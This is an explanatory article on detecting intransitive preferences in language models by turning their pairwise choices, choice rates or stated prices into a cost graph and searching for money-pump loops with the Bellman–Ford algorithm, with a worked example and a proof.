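# Testing language models for intransitive preferences by searching for negative-cost cycles

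## What an intransitive preference is and how it can be exploited

Preferences are intransitive when someone prefers B to A and C to B but does not prefer C to A. Suppose a language model has item A and pays a trader $1 to swap it for B. It then pays $1 to swap B for C, and another $1 to swap C for A. The model now has the item it started with and $3 less, and if its choices stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, a money pump.

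A tester can search for money pumps systematically. The tester collects a model's judgements on many pairs of items and treats the items as points in a network whose links carry costs. A standard algorithm can then search the network for a loop of trades that would leave the model poorer.

### Preference, transitivity and ranking

An agent prefers B to A if it ranks B strictly above A, and is indifferent between them if it regards them as equally good. B is "at least as good as" A if the agent prefers B or is indifferent. Preferences are complete if, for any two items, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A.

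A cycle is a closed chain of strict preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. Preferences can also be intransitive without such a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers B to A and C to B, but is indifferent between A and C. It treats A as at least as good as C, and C as at least as good as B, but does not treat A as at least as good as B. A trader can profit from this agent too, by charging it to trade A for B and then B for C, and letting it trade C back for A for free.

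For a finite set of items, numbers can represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred items and equal numbers for ties, exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states this as a theorem. Each item can be scored by counting the items it is at least as good as, including itself. If C is at least as good as B, then by transitivity C is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so C's score is no lower. If the agent strictly prefers C, then C's count also includes C itself, which B's does not, so C's score is higher. Because completeness means the agent can compare every pair, a higher score always indicates a preferred item and equal scores always indicate a tie. No scores can represent a cycle in which the agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, because B would need a higher score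 than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C.

A person can have cyclic preferences without being careless. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a job candidate in 1955 whose dean has three contracts ready: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more, the associate post to the assistant one because the title is better for slightly less money, and the full post to the associate one for the same reason. Each swap costs a $20 bribe. After three swaps the candidate holds the original offer and is $60 poorer.

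The comparison depends on salary when the gap is $1,000 and on title when the gap is $500. Philosophers disagree about whether such a shift is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Larry Temkin, who holds that different features may properly count in different comparisons, with John Broome, who holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Testing a language model doesn't require settling this dispute, because a loop of choices that loses money does so on either view.

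To get from a cycle to a loss, Gustafsson argues that a strict preference must have some margin, so there is some amount, perhaps tiny, that the agent would pay to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces the money pump to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to a fuller version from 1955, and explains what it requires. It must be possible to combine the items with money, and each preferred swap must still be worth some payment to the agent, whatever trades came before. An agent that prefers B to A but never pays for anything avoids the loss, and one that foresees the whole series of offers may avoid it by refusing one of them. A cycle in a model's answers is therefore grounds to suspect a money pump, but only actual offers can confirm it.

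### What "preference" means for a language model

Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. Many economists have treated it as the pattern of choice itself, which they call revealed preference. Work on language models generally needs only the economists' sense. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the word to mean that a model behaves as if its choices came from an ordering of the items, and they make no claim about the mechanism. A model's preference, in this sense, is a regularity in its choices when it is asked in a specified way. The test does not show whether the model has any inner experience of wanting one item more than another.

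Instructions that force a choice make a model's preferences nearly complete, because the model will usually pick an option from every pair, including pairs on which a person might decline to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a hard comparison is two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a model given the words "long explanations of AI are" might assign "dull" a probability of 0.4 and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. A pair of items therefore has a choice probability, which is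 how often the model picks one item over the other when asked in a stated way. "The model prefers B to A" means that it picks B more than half the time. A tester can estimate the choice probability by asking many times. Some models also expose their token probabilities, and Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the choice probabilities directly from these.

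A single round of questions can make a model look intransitive when its overall tendencies are not. Suppose a model picks B over A 70% of the time, C over B 70% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. These tendencies fit the ranking C, B, A. But if we ask each question once and the answers are independent, they will form a cycle in about 17% of rounds (9.8% in one direction and 7.2% in the other).

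Goldstein goes further and argues that cycles are bound to occur. On this view, picking the text most likely to follow a prompt cannot always imitate picking the option with the highest expected value. The argument depends on assumptions about how an ideally rational model would distribute its token probabilities, and Goldstein acknowledges that it is strongest when each question arrives in a separate conversation. Testers also want to know how often a particular model cycles and over which items, and the argument does not show this.

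### From choices to a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. In a preference graph, each point is an item, and a link from A to B represents giving up A and receiving B. Every pair of items has a link in each direction, so ten items make 45 pairs and 90 links. A cycle is a route along the links that ends where it began.

In the money version of the test, each link's cost is minus the model's premium, which is the most the model will pay for that swap. The premium is negative if the model would have to be paid to make the swap. The three $1 swaps at the start each have a cost of −1, so their costs sum to −3. The search looks for negative-cost cycles, which are loops whose costs sum to less than zero.

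A consistent agent has no negative-cost cycles. Suppose it values A at $2, B at $3 and C at $5. It will pay up to $1 to trade A for B and up to $2 to trade B for C, and it will want at least $3 to trade C back for A. If the $3 it receives counts as a negative cost, the costs sum to zero. The same is true of every cycle when the cost of each trade is the difference between two fixed values.

Suppose a model pays $1 to swap A for B and $1 to swap B for C, then accepts $1.50 to go back from C to A. Its ranking of C over B over A is consistent, but it has still lost 50 cents. The search therefore detects inconsistent amounts as well as inconsistent orderings, and the tester has to look at the individual links to see which kind it has found.

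Loops of more than three items also matter. If every pair has a strict winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose the model prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D. If it prefers A to C, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers C to A, then A, C and D form one. But when some pairs are tied or missing, a longer cycle may contain no cycle of three. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) illustrates a cycle of four items that a score computed on three items at a time cannot capture. The argument also doesn't hold for premiums in general, which can add up to a loss round four items but not round any three.

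The tester picks a set of items and asks the model about every pair many times, in both orders and in several wordings. The answers are converted to costs, using either the premiums the model states or the log-odds of its choices (the logarithm of a choice probability divided by its complement, which is zero at an even split). The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard way to find lowest-cost routes, then either returns a negative-cost cycle or shows that there is none. If it returns one, the tester calculates how often a consistent chooser with random error would produce a loop whose total cost is at least as negative. The tester also checks whether the loop survives changes of order and wording, and whether a model that switches between several consistent rankings would give the same answers. Finally, the tester offers the model the trades in the loop in sequence and records whether it ends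 with its starting item and less money. A loop that passes every check is evidence of a cycle in the model's preferences, or of inconsistent premiums, that someone could exploit.

### Why run the test

People often use a model's judgements as if they were consistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, study models that compare households in need of housing, or patients in an emergency department, two at a time. Another method then has to combine the comparisons into a single ranked list. If the comparisons contain cycles, that method must override some of them, and a household's place in the queue depends partly on which ones.

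Fitted utilities have the same weakness. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, gives each item one score and makes the probability of choosing one item over another depend on the difference between their scores. Chawla and colleagues point out that any cycle in the data then counts as noise around a single ordering. Fitting the model produces scores whether or not such an ordering exists.

Predicting a model's behavior also depends on its consistency. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* describes a method for inferring how much weight a model implicitly gives to different errors from its decisions in medical diagnosis, partly to see whether it pursues a goal consistently. Wasson and colleagues make a related point about moral choices. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no ranking of the wrongs could have produced its answers,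 however sensible its justification for each.

The test needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions that have none, such as which of two jokes is funnier. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that consistency checks in general have this advantage because they require only the model's own responses, and that a computer can generate the questions cheaply and in large numbers. But passing the test is very weak evidence that a model's answers are good. A model that always picks the same wrong answer gets a perfect score, as PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* acknowledges of its own measures.

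### Known parts, new combination

Most parts of this test already exist. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) runs Bellman–Ford on similar graphs to find either a utility function that fits or a negative cycle, which shows that no utility function fits. In the theory of consumer choice, *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines a money pump as a rearrangement of a consumer's purchases that earns a trader a positive total profit, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses the cycles in a graph to measure the consumer's losses from money pumps.

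The closest work on language models looks for cycles without assigning them costs, so it treats a cycle of 51% majorities the same as a cycle of 99% majorities. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) finds cycles in a model's comparisons using Tarjan's algorithm, which identifies groups of items that lie on common cycles. PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency*, part of the documentation for a Python package, looks for them in GPT-4o-mini's choices among five software libraries, using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to trace the model's preferences through chains of choices of any length. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does use the strength of preferences, adding up log-odds around three-item cycles, but as a penalty term in an optimisation, not to search for cycles.

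No published study appears to have run Bellman–Ford, or any other search for negative-cost cycles, on a language model's preferences. The most likely exception is *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper. Andrews credits them with building money pumps against language models but does not describe how they found the trades.

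## Asking the questions and turning the answers into costs

Before searching a preference graph, a tester has to turn the model's answers into a cost for every link. The tester can record which of two items the model picks, measure how often it picks each one, or ask how much it would pay to swap one for the other. Each approach has its own rule for setting costs, and a model can have a negative-cost cycle under one rule and none under another.

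Whichever approach the tester uses, they ask each question in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model could adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

### Plain choices

The simplest method is to describe two items and ask the model to choose one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tells a model that it makes all of a user's decisions, describes two hotel rooms as scenarios A and B, and instructs it to answer with a single letter. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also accepts "Indifferent" as an answer. In one of its tests, the model compares three acts, two at a time: telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent when that results in a death.

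The tester asks about each pair several times and counts which item wins more often. Each pair then gets one link, from the losing item to the winning one, because the model would give up the loser to receive the winner. Every link costs −1. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, the links run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, forming a cycle with a total cost of −3. If C beats A instead, the third link runs from A to C and there is no cycle. Under this rule, a negative-cost cycle is the same as a cycle in the majority choices.

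The rule works only because it leaves out the reverse links. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar scheme that scores each pair +1 in one direction and −1 in the other. The scores around any three items total ±1 or ±3, and only ±3 indicates a cycle. Searching for negative totals under that scheme would produce false positives. For example, if a model consistently ranks C over B over A, the loop from A to B to C and back to A would cost −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

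Tied options can have links in both directions, each with a cost of 0. A loop is then negative if it contains at least one strict preference, so the search also detects an agent that prefers B to A and C to B but is indifferent between A and C. An even split of wins is weak evidence of indifference, though, since a model with a slight preference will sometimes produce one by chance.

### Choice rates

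Plain choices treat a narrow majority like a unanimous one. To keep the strength of each preference, the tester can use log-odds. If p is the rate at which the model picks j over i, the cost of the link from i to j is

cost(i, j) = −log(p / (1 − p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. A rate of 50% gives a cost of 0, 60% gives −0.405 and 90% gives −2.197. The model picks i over j at the rate 1 − p, so the reverse link has a cost of the same size and the opposite sign. Both links stay in the graph.

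The tester can estimate p by counting answers, or read it from the model's token probabilities where these are available. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* explains why a single reading is enough when the model answers with one token. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The log-odds between the tokens "A" and "B" equal the difference between their logits divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Changing the temperature multiplies every cost by the same factor, so it can't change the sign of a loop's total cost. These results don't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its final answer depends on reasoning that varies from run to run. The tester has to sample complete responses from such a model.

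Log-odds are useful here because of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s and sets the probability of choosing j over i at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i)).

Under this model, the log-odds equal s_j − s_i, the difference between the two scores. They therefore sum to zero around every loop, as a consistent agent's premiums do.

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, all routes between two items give the same total, so the tester can give one item a score of zero and find each other item's score by adding log-odds along any route to it. Jiang and colleagues show that when the data cover every pair, checking the loops of three is enough. The search with log-odds costs therefore tests whether the model's choice rates fit Bradley–Terry.

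A model's preferences can be transitive and still fail to fit Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C, which is transitive. But the loop from C to B to A and back to C costs −0.405 − 0.405 + 0.405 = −0.405, so the search flags it. A beats C too rarely to fit Bradley–Terry, which adds the two log-odds of 0.405 to get 0.811 and so predicts a rate of 69%.

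These rates also pass two common tests of consistency for random choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. Singh and Davidov (2024) point out in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* that requiring every comparison to equal a difference between two scores is a stronger condition than either. The 60% pattern could come from a simple chooser that ranks A over B over C and gives the wrong answer at random 40% of the time, however far apart the items are.

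Every majority cycle has a negative cost under log-odds, because each link in it points to an item that wins more than half the time. So this version of the test finds all the strict cycles that plain choices would reveal, plus many loops that are not cycles of preference. It will flag something in almost any model, because a loop with a positive total has a negative total in the opposite direction, and measured rates almost never cancel exactly. A negative total is meaningful only if it is more negative than chance would produce, and that threshold depends partly on the number of samples.

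Unanimous answers cause a separate problem. If the model picks B over A in all 20 trials, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a win to each side, which gives log(20.5 / 0.5) = 3.71. But suppose the model also picks C over B and C over A in all 20 trials. Each preference then has log-odds of 3.71, and the loop from A to B to C and back to A costs −3.71 − 3.71 + 3.71 = −3.71. The search flags a consistent model because unanimous answers in 20 trials give the preference for C over A the same log-odds as the other two, even if it is stronger. Log-odds costs are informative only for pairs on which the model's answers vary.

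Jiang and colleagues also describe a linear cost, which uses the difference between the two choice rates instead of log-odds. In the 60% example, it predicts 70% instead of 69%. But if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, it predicts that A beats C an impossible 130% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 98.8%.

The strength of a model's preference also seems less stable than its direction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Their choices between pairs were nearly always transitive, but adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others changed the odds between the original two. The average score on the paper's index of this effect corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds for Gemma 4 and a change of about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. A loop that depends on the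 exact size of the log-odds may therefore disappear when the tester changes the set of options, even if the majority order stays the same.

### Prices

Neither plain choices nor choice rates measure how much money a model would lose. To calculate the loss, the tester needs the premium the model would pay for each swap. The cost of each link is minus that premium.

The tester can ask for the premium directly: "You own item i. What is the most you would pay to swap it for item j? Give a negative amount if someone would have to pay you." This takes one question per link, plus repeats, but the price a model gives may not match the offers it would accept.

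The alternative is to make offers at many prices and record whether the model accepts each one. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, used this method to find how much money six models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience, such as waiting another 60 minutes for an appointment. They offered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and repeated each offer five times. They then fitted a curve to the yes-or-no answers and defined a model's price as the amount it would accept half the time. For the 60-minute wait, the price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

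Halving the price range after each answer takes fewer questions than testing a grid of prices, but it works only if the answers switch once, from no to yes, as the offer improves. Cedro and colleagues found exceptions. Some models tended to reject exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, although they accepted nearby amounts. Every model, in at least one scenario, rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience at all. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. A grid reveals these exceptions, whereas a halving search could return the wrong price because of them.

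At the 50% point, the model accepts the price only half the time. If its answers are independent, a trader attempting a loop of three swaps would complete it on the first attempt about one time in eight. A tester who wants to know how much a trader could reliably extract should use a price that the model nearly always accepts, which will give a smaller loss.

Reusens and colleagues infer prices from choices instead. They had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, then fitted a model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a room's value. Comparing the weight on a feature with the weight on price gives that feature's value in money. This method is unsuitable for finding money pumps because it assumes the consistency that the test is meant to check. Any premium it produces is the difference between two fixed values, so every loop sums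 to zero. Their results are still a warning about small models. They had to leave out Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two others because they found that such models tended to pick whichever room came first, or appeared to prefer higher prices.

### A consistent ranking can still lose money

Suppose a model ranks A over B over C. It pays $5 to go from C to B and $5 to go from B to A, then accepts $7 to return from A to C. The costs of −5, −5 and +7 sum to −3, so the model has lost $3. Asking the model only to choose between options would not reveal the problem, because only the amounts are inconsistent.

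There is still a cycle here, but it is over bundles of an item and some money. Suppose the model starts with C and $100. It moves to B and $95, then to A and $90, then to C and $97. If these prices are its exact limits, it is indifferent at each step. A trader can make each offer one cent more generous and still make $2.97. The model then strictly prefers each bundle to the one before it, but it also prefers the first bundle to the last, because C with $100 is better than C with $97.03.

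This reasoning assumes that money has a constant value to the model, so the model's premium for a swap doesn't depend on how much money it has. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. The assumption matters because the tester asks about each swap separately, but in a real series of trades the model's balance changes at every step.

A consistent agent can fail the test if the assumption is false. Suppose someone values a bus pass less as they get richer. With $100 and no pass, they would pay up to $20 for one. With $100 and a pass, they would sell it for $15, because they regard having $115 without the pass as equally good. Treating these answers as link costs gives −20 + 15 = −5, an apparent loss of $5. But after buying the pass for $20 they would have only $80, and at that balance they would want $20 to sell it, so the trader would make nothing. To reduce this risk, the tester can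 state the model's balance in every question and keep the prices small relative to it. The tester can then recheck any loop the search finds, updating the balance after each swap.

### Buying prices and selling prices

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the endowment effect. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) calls it one of the most robust findings in behavioral economics and cites meta-analyses that report large gaps, especially for goods that people don't normally trade.

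Such a gap protects an agent from money pumps. Suppose the model in the $3 example needed an extra $1 per swap to give up whatever it held. It would pay $4 instead of $5 for each of the first two swaps and demand $8 instead of $7 for the last. The loop would then cost −4 − 4 + 8 = 0, and the trader would make nothing, though the underlying comparisons would be just as inconsistent as before. Finding no negative cycle in a graph of prices shows that a trader can't profit from those prices, but not that they come from a single set of values.

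Language models may reverse the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the most they would pay for a mug, a notebook, an umbrella and other small goods, and the least they would accept to sell them. On average, every model tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices. Qwen3-4B would buy for up to $7.89 and sell for as little as $5.17. If "no item" is one of the points in the graph, buying and then selling forms a loop of two links, with a cost of −7.89 + 5.17 = −2.72.

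The model may have taken a request to sell as a sign that it wanted to get rid of the item. To check this, the researchers told Qwen3-4B that the item was an unexpected gift and that someone else had asked to buy it. The average selling price was then $4.13, slightly more than the $3.84 it gave when the prompt said it wanted to get rid of the item, but still far below the buying price. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful may default to what seems a fair price instead of looking after their own interests. The experiment collected only stated prices and involved no trades.

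A tester should check every pair for a two-link loop before searching for longer ones. Otherwise the search may keep returning the same gap between buying and selling prices. To look separately for inconsistencies among three or more items, the tester can average the prices in the two directions. If the model would pay $6 to go from A to B and accept $4 to go back, the averaged graph uses a price of $5 both ways. This removes the gap, but the model would not necessarily lose money on a loop found in the averaged graph.

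### Exchange rates

When items come in quantities, the model can trade one for another directly instead of using money. The tester asks for the largest number of units of i that the model would give up for one unit of j. The cost of the link is minus the logarithm of this exchange rate.

Suppose a model will trade two apples for a pear, three pears for a melon, and a melon for five apples. Starting with six apples, it can get three pears, then one melon, then five apples, so it loses one apple. The exchange rates, measured as the amount given up per unit received, are 2, 3 and 1/5. Their product is 1.2, and any product greater than 1 means the model ends with less than it started with. Each trade's cost is the negative logarithm of its rate, so costs can be added instead of multiplying rates. The costs here are −0.693, −1.099 and +1.609, which add up to −0.182, so the loop is a negative-cost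 cycle.

The same method works for currency markets. In *Non-conservative optimal transport*, Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025) represent a market as a graph of exchange rates. They prove that a connected market has a consistent set of prices exactly when the rates around every loop multiply to at most 1, and they note that the Bellman–Ford algorithm can check this. In a test of a language model, the model takes the place of the market, and the tester looks for a series of exchanges that the model would accept at a loss to itself.

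Products below 1 are normal in a market because dealers buy at a lower price than they sell. Like the endowment effect in the money version, this price gap makes each exchange cost the trader a little, so small inconsistencies become unprofitable to exploit.

Kováčová and colleagues assume that traders can exchange any quantity at the same rate, and a tester who uses exchange rates has to make a similar assumption. A model that would give two apples for one pear might not give 200 apples for 100 pears, so the questions should use quantities close to those in the eventual trades.

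### Whether a model's prices fit one set of values

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prices that models give could all come from one set of dollar values. They gave six models a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and asked two kinds of question. An item question asked for the most this person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. An offer question listed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If the person would pay up to $400 for the first flight and $460 for the second, and both are listed at $350, the answer to the offer question should be a $60 increase.

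The study covered 43 items and used three descriptions for each type of item, which made nine groups of questions. Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times. For each group, the researchers gave the items the dollar values that best fit the average answers, then measured the typical remaining error (the root mean squared error). They also simulated how large this error would be if one set of values were correct and the answers varied only at random.

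Five of the six models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table gives the average remaining error for each type of item as a percentage of listed prices. In dollars, the average error ranges from $7.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on flights to $247.20 for Qwen on hotels. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which two ways of valuing the same difference disagreed by more than random variation would explain.

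| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Direct answer against sum of steps | Offer answer against item answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% |
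| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Qwen's low failure rate doesn't mean it was more consistent. It had the largest errors of any model for flights and hotels. Its answers also varied more between runs, which made inconsistency harder to distinguish from noise. The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others because the hotel questions involved only three rooms, priced from $100 to $1,000 a night.

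In the test closest to a search for cycles, the researchers asked for the difference between two offers directly, then asked about each step of a route between them through a third offer. If one set of values fits all the answers, the steps add up to the direct answer. The sum and the direct answer often differed by too much to be random, but this changed which offer came out ahead in at most 4 of 96 comparisons for any model. Reversals were more common between offer questions and item questions, in 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons, so the kind of question sometimes determined which option the model appeared to favor.

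Longer routes increased the disagreement. In a smaller experiment, the researchers divided a single change, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into as many as 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16. All six models had larger gaps with eight or 16 steps than with two, although the experiment included only four such changes. A search that allows long loops is therefore likely to find larger totals.

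These results show that the prices don't fit one set of values, but not that a trader could profit from them. Ford and colleagues did not ask about the same swaps in reverse. If a model required enough extra money to swap back, the difference between the two directions could offset the inconsistency. The models were also judging what another person would pay, each kind of question had one fixed wording, and the analysis assumes that money has a constant value.

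### Which costs to use

Plain choices are the natural starting point for turning a model's comparisons into a ranked list, such as a queue for housing. A cycle in the majority choices means that no ranking agrees with all of them, and the test requires no assumption about how choice rates should combine. The tester can still account for the strength of each preference by keeping only the links to majority winners and replacing each link's cost of −1 with its log-odds cost. Every loop is then a real majority cycle, and loops with lopsided majorities have more negative costs per link than loops with narrow ones.

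Log-odds costs with links in both directions suit someone who plans to fit Bradley–Terry scores and wants to know whether the scores would misrepresent the model. A general test of fit is useful alongside the loop search because it measures the overall disagreement between the scores and the data, while the search finds where that disagreement is worst. Singh and Davidov describe a test for comparisons with numerical answers, such as prices, and explain that their approach extends to plain choices. It finds the best-fitting scores, then adds up the squared differences between the observed comparisons and those the scores predict, giving more weight to pairs with more data. With ten items there are 45 comparisons but only nine score differences to fit, which leaves 36 independent ways for the data to disagree with the scores.

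If the model will spend money or trade resources, the tester needs prices or exchange rates, since only these measure the size of the loss. They also take the most work to collect. Ten items have 90 links, so making 500 offers per price, as Cedro and colleagues did, would require 45,000 answers. The tester can reduce that number by asking the model to state all 90 premiums directly, running the search, and then making yes-or-no offers only for the links in the loops it finds.

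## Searching the graph with the Bellman–Ford algorithm

Once every link has a cost, the tester can look for a loop whose total cost is negative. Adding up the loops one at a time soon becomes impractical, because ten items can form 1,112,073 different loops and eleven can form about ten times as many. The Bellman–Ford algorithm can determine whether ten items contain a negative loop with at most 900 comparisons.

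The Bellman–Ford algorithm dates from the 1950s and is usually used to find the lowest-cost route from one point in a network to every other point. A negative-cost cycle makes this impossible, because another trip round the cycle always lowers the route's total cost. The algorithm can detect when this happens. Cherkassky and Goldberg (1999), in *Negative-cycle detection algorithms*, mention currency arbitrage as a direct use of such detection.

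### The steps

The algorithm keeps two records for each item. The distance is the lowest cost found so far for any route that ends at the item. The predecessor is the item that comes just before it on that route. For n items, the steps are:

1. Set every distance to 0 and leave every predecessor blank.
2. Go through all the links. For the link from i to j, add the link's cost to i's distance. If the sum is lower than j's distance, make it j's new distance and record i as j's predecessor.
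3. Repeat step 2 up to n times in all. Each run through the links is a pass.
4. If a pass changes nothing, stop, because there is no negative-cost cycle. If a distance still falls in pass n, there is one.
5. To recover the cycle, start from an item whose distance fell in pass n and follow the predecessors back until an item repeats. The links between its two appearances, read forwards, are the cycle.

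Textbook versions of Bellman–Ford start from a single point and give every other point an infinite initial distance. Setting every initial distance to 0 has the same effect as adding an extra starting point with a link of length 0 to each existing point. No link leads back to the extra point, so it creates no new loops, and a single search covers the whole graph even if some pairs are missing.

### An example by hand

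Suppose a model gives these premiums for swaps among three items.

| Swap | Premium | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | $3 | −3 |
| A to C | $3 | −3 |
| B to A | −$5 | 5 |
| B to C | $2 | −2 |
| C to A | −$4 | 4 |
| C to B | −$4 | 4 |

The first pass goes through the links in the order of the table. The link from A to B gives 0 − 3 = −3, so B's distance falls to −3. The link from A to C also lowers C's distance to −3. The link from B to A gives −3 + 5 = 2, which is above A's distance of 0, so A's distance doesn't change. The link from B to C gives −3 − 2 = −5, so C's distance falls to −5 and its predecessor changes from A to B. The link from C to A gives −5 + 4 = −1, which lowers A's distance to −1. The link from C to B also gives −1, so B's distance stays at −3.

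| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| After pass 2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| After pass 3 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

The graph has three items and the distances still fall in the third pass, so it has a negative-cost cycle. A's predecessor is C, C's is B, and B's is A, so the cycle runs from A to B to C and back to A. Its cost is −3 − 2 + 4 = −1. The model pays $5, gets $4 back and ends with the item it started with, so it loses $1 each time around the cycle.

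No other loop makes money for a trader. Swapping back and forth costs the trader 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. Trading through all three items in the reverse order costs 6. The model ranks the items consistently, C over B over A, so a test that recorded only its choices would not detect a problem.

Taking the links in a different order can change the distances after each pass, but not the verdict.

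### Why it works

A route that visits no item twice has at most n − 1 links. After k passes, every distance is at most the cost of the cheapest route with up to k links, because each pass adds a link to the routes covered by the previous pass. After n − 1 passes, this includes every route without repeats. If the graph has no negative-cost cycle, repeating an item can't make a route cheaper, so the distances are final and pass n changes nothing.

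If there is a negative-cost cycle, every pass must change at least one distance. Suppose a pass changed none. Then for every link from i to j, j's distance would be at most i's distance plus the cost of the link. When we add these inequalities around any cycle, each item's distance appears on both sides and cancels, so the cycle's total cost must be at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that some cycle has negative cost.

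The predecessors lead to a negative-cost loop for a similar reason. When the algorithm records i as j's predecessor, j's distance equals i's distance plus the cost of the link from i to j. After that, i's distance may fall but never rises. When a new predecessor closes a loop, i's distance plus the cost of the closing link is strictly lower than j's old distance. On every other link in the loop, the corresponding sum is no higher than the distance of the item the link leads to. When these inequalities are added together, the distances cancel again, leaving a total cost below zero.

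In the example, the predecessors already form a loop after the first pass, so a program could have stopped there. But Cherkassky and Goldberg show that such loops can appear and then vanish as the algorithm assigns new predecessors. They also prove that the predecessors always contain a loop from the first change in pass n onwards, so it is safe to wait until then.

Computers store most log-odds with tiny rounding errors, so a loop that should total zero may come out at about −0.0000000000000001. The program should ignore any decrease in a path's total that is smaller than a set tolerance. Stating premiums in whole cents avoids the problem.

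### What it means to find no cycle

With two of the premiums changed, the model will pay $6 to go from A to C and needs $8 to go from C to A. The first pass gives distances of 0 for A, −3 for B and −6 for C. The second pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops and the graph has no negative-cost cycle.

Fixed values can explain these premiums. Suppose A is worth $0 to the model, B $4 and C $7. The model pays $3 to gain $4 of value by moving from A to B, $2 to gain $3 by moving from B to C, and $6 to gain $7 by moving from A to C. For the reverse swaps, it requires $5 to give up $4 of value, $4 to give up $3, and $8 to give up $7. These premiums fit a single set of values if every swap must leave the model $1 better off.

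No set of values for A, B and C can explain the original premiums. The model will pay $3 to go from A to B, so B must be worth at least $3 more than A. It will pay $2 to go from B to C, so C must be worth at least $2 more than B. C must then be worth at least $5 more than A, but the model will give up C for A and $4.

The general result is that a preference graph has no negative-cost cycle exactly when the tester can give each item i a value v_i such that, for every link,

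premium(i, j) ≤ v_j − v_i.

In words, the model never pays more for a swap than the gain in value.

To prove one direction, suppose that such values exist. Around any loop, each value is added once and subtracted once, so the gains sum to zero. The premiums therefore sum to zero or less. Each cost is the negative of a premium, so the costs sum to zero or more, and the loop is not negative.

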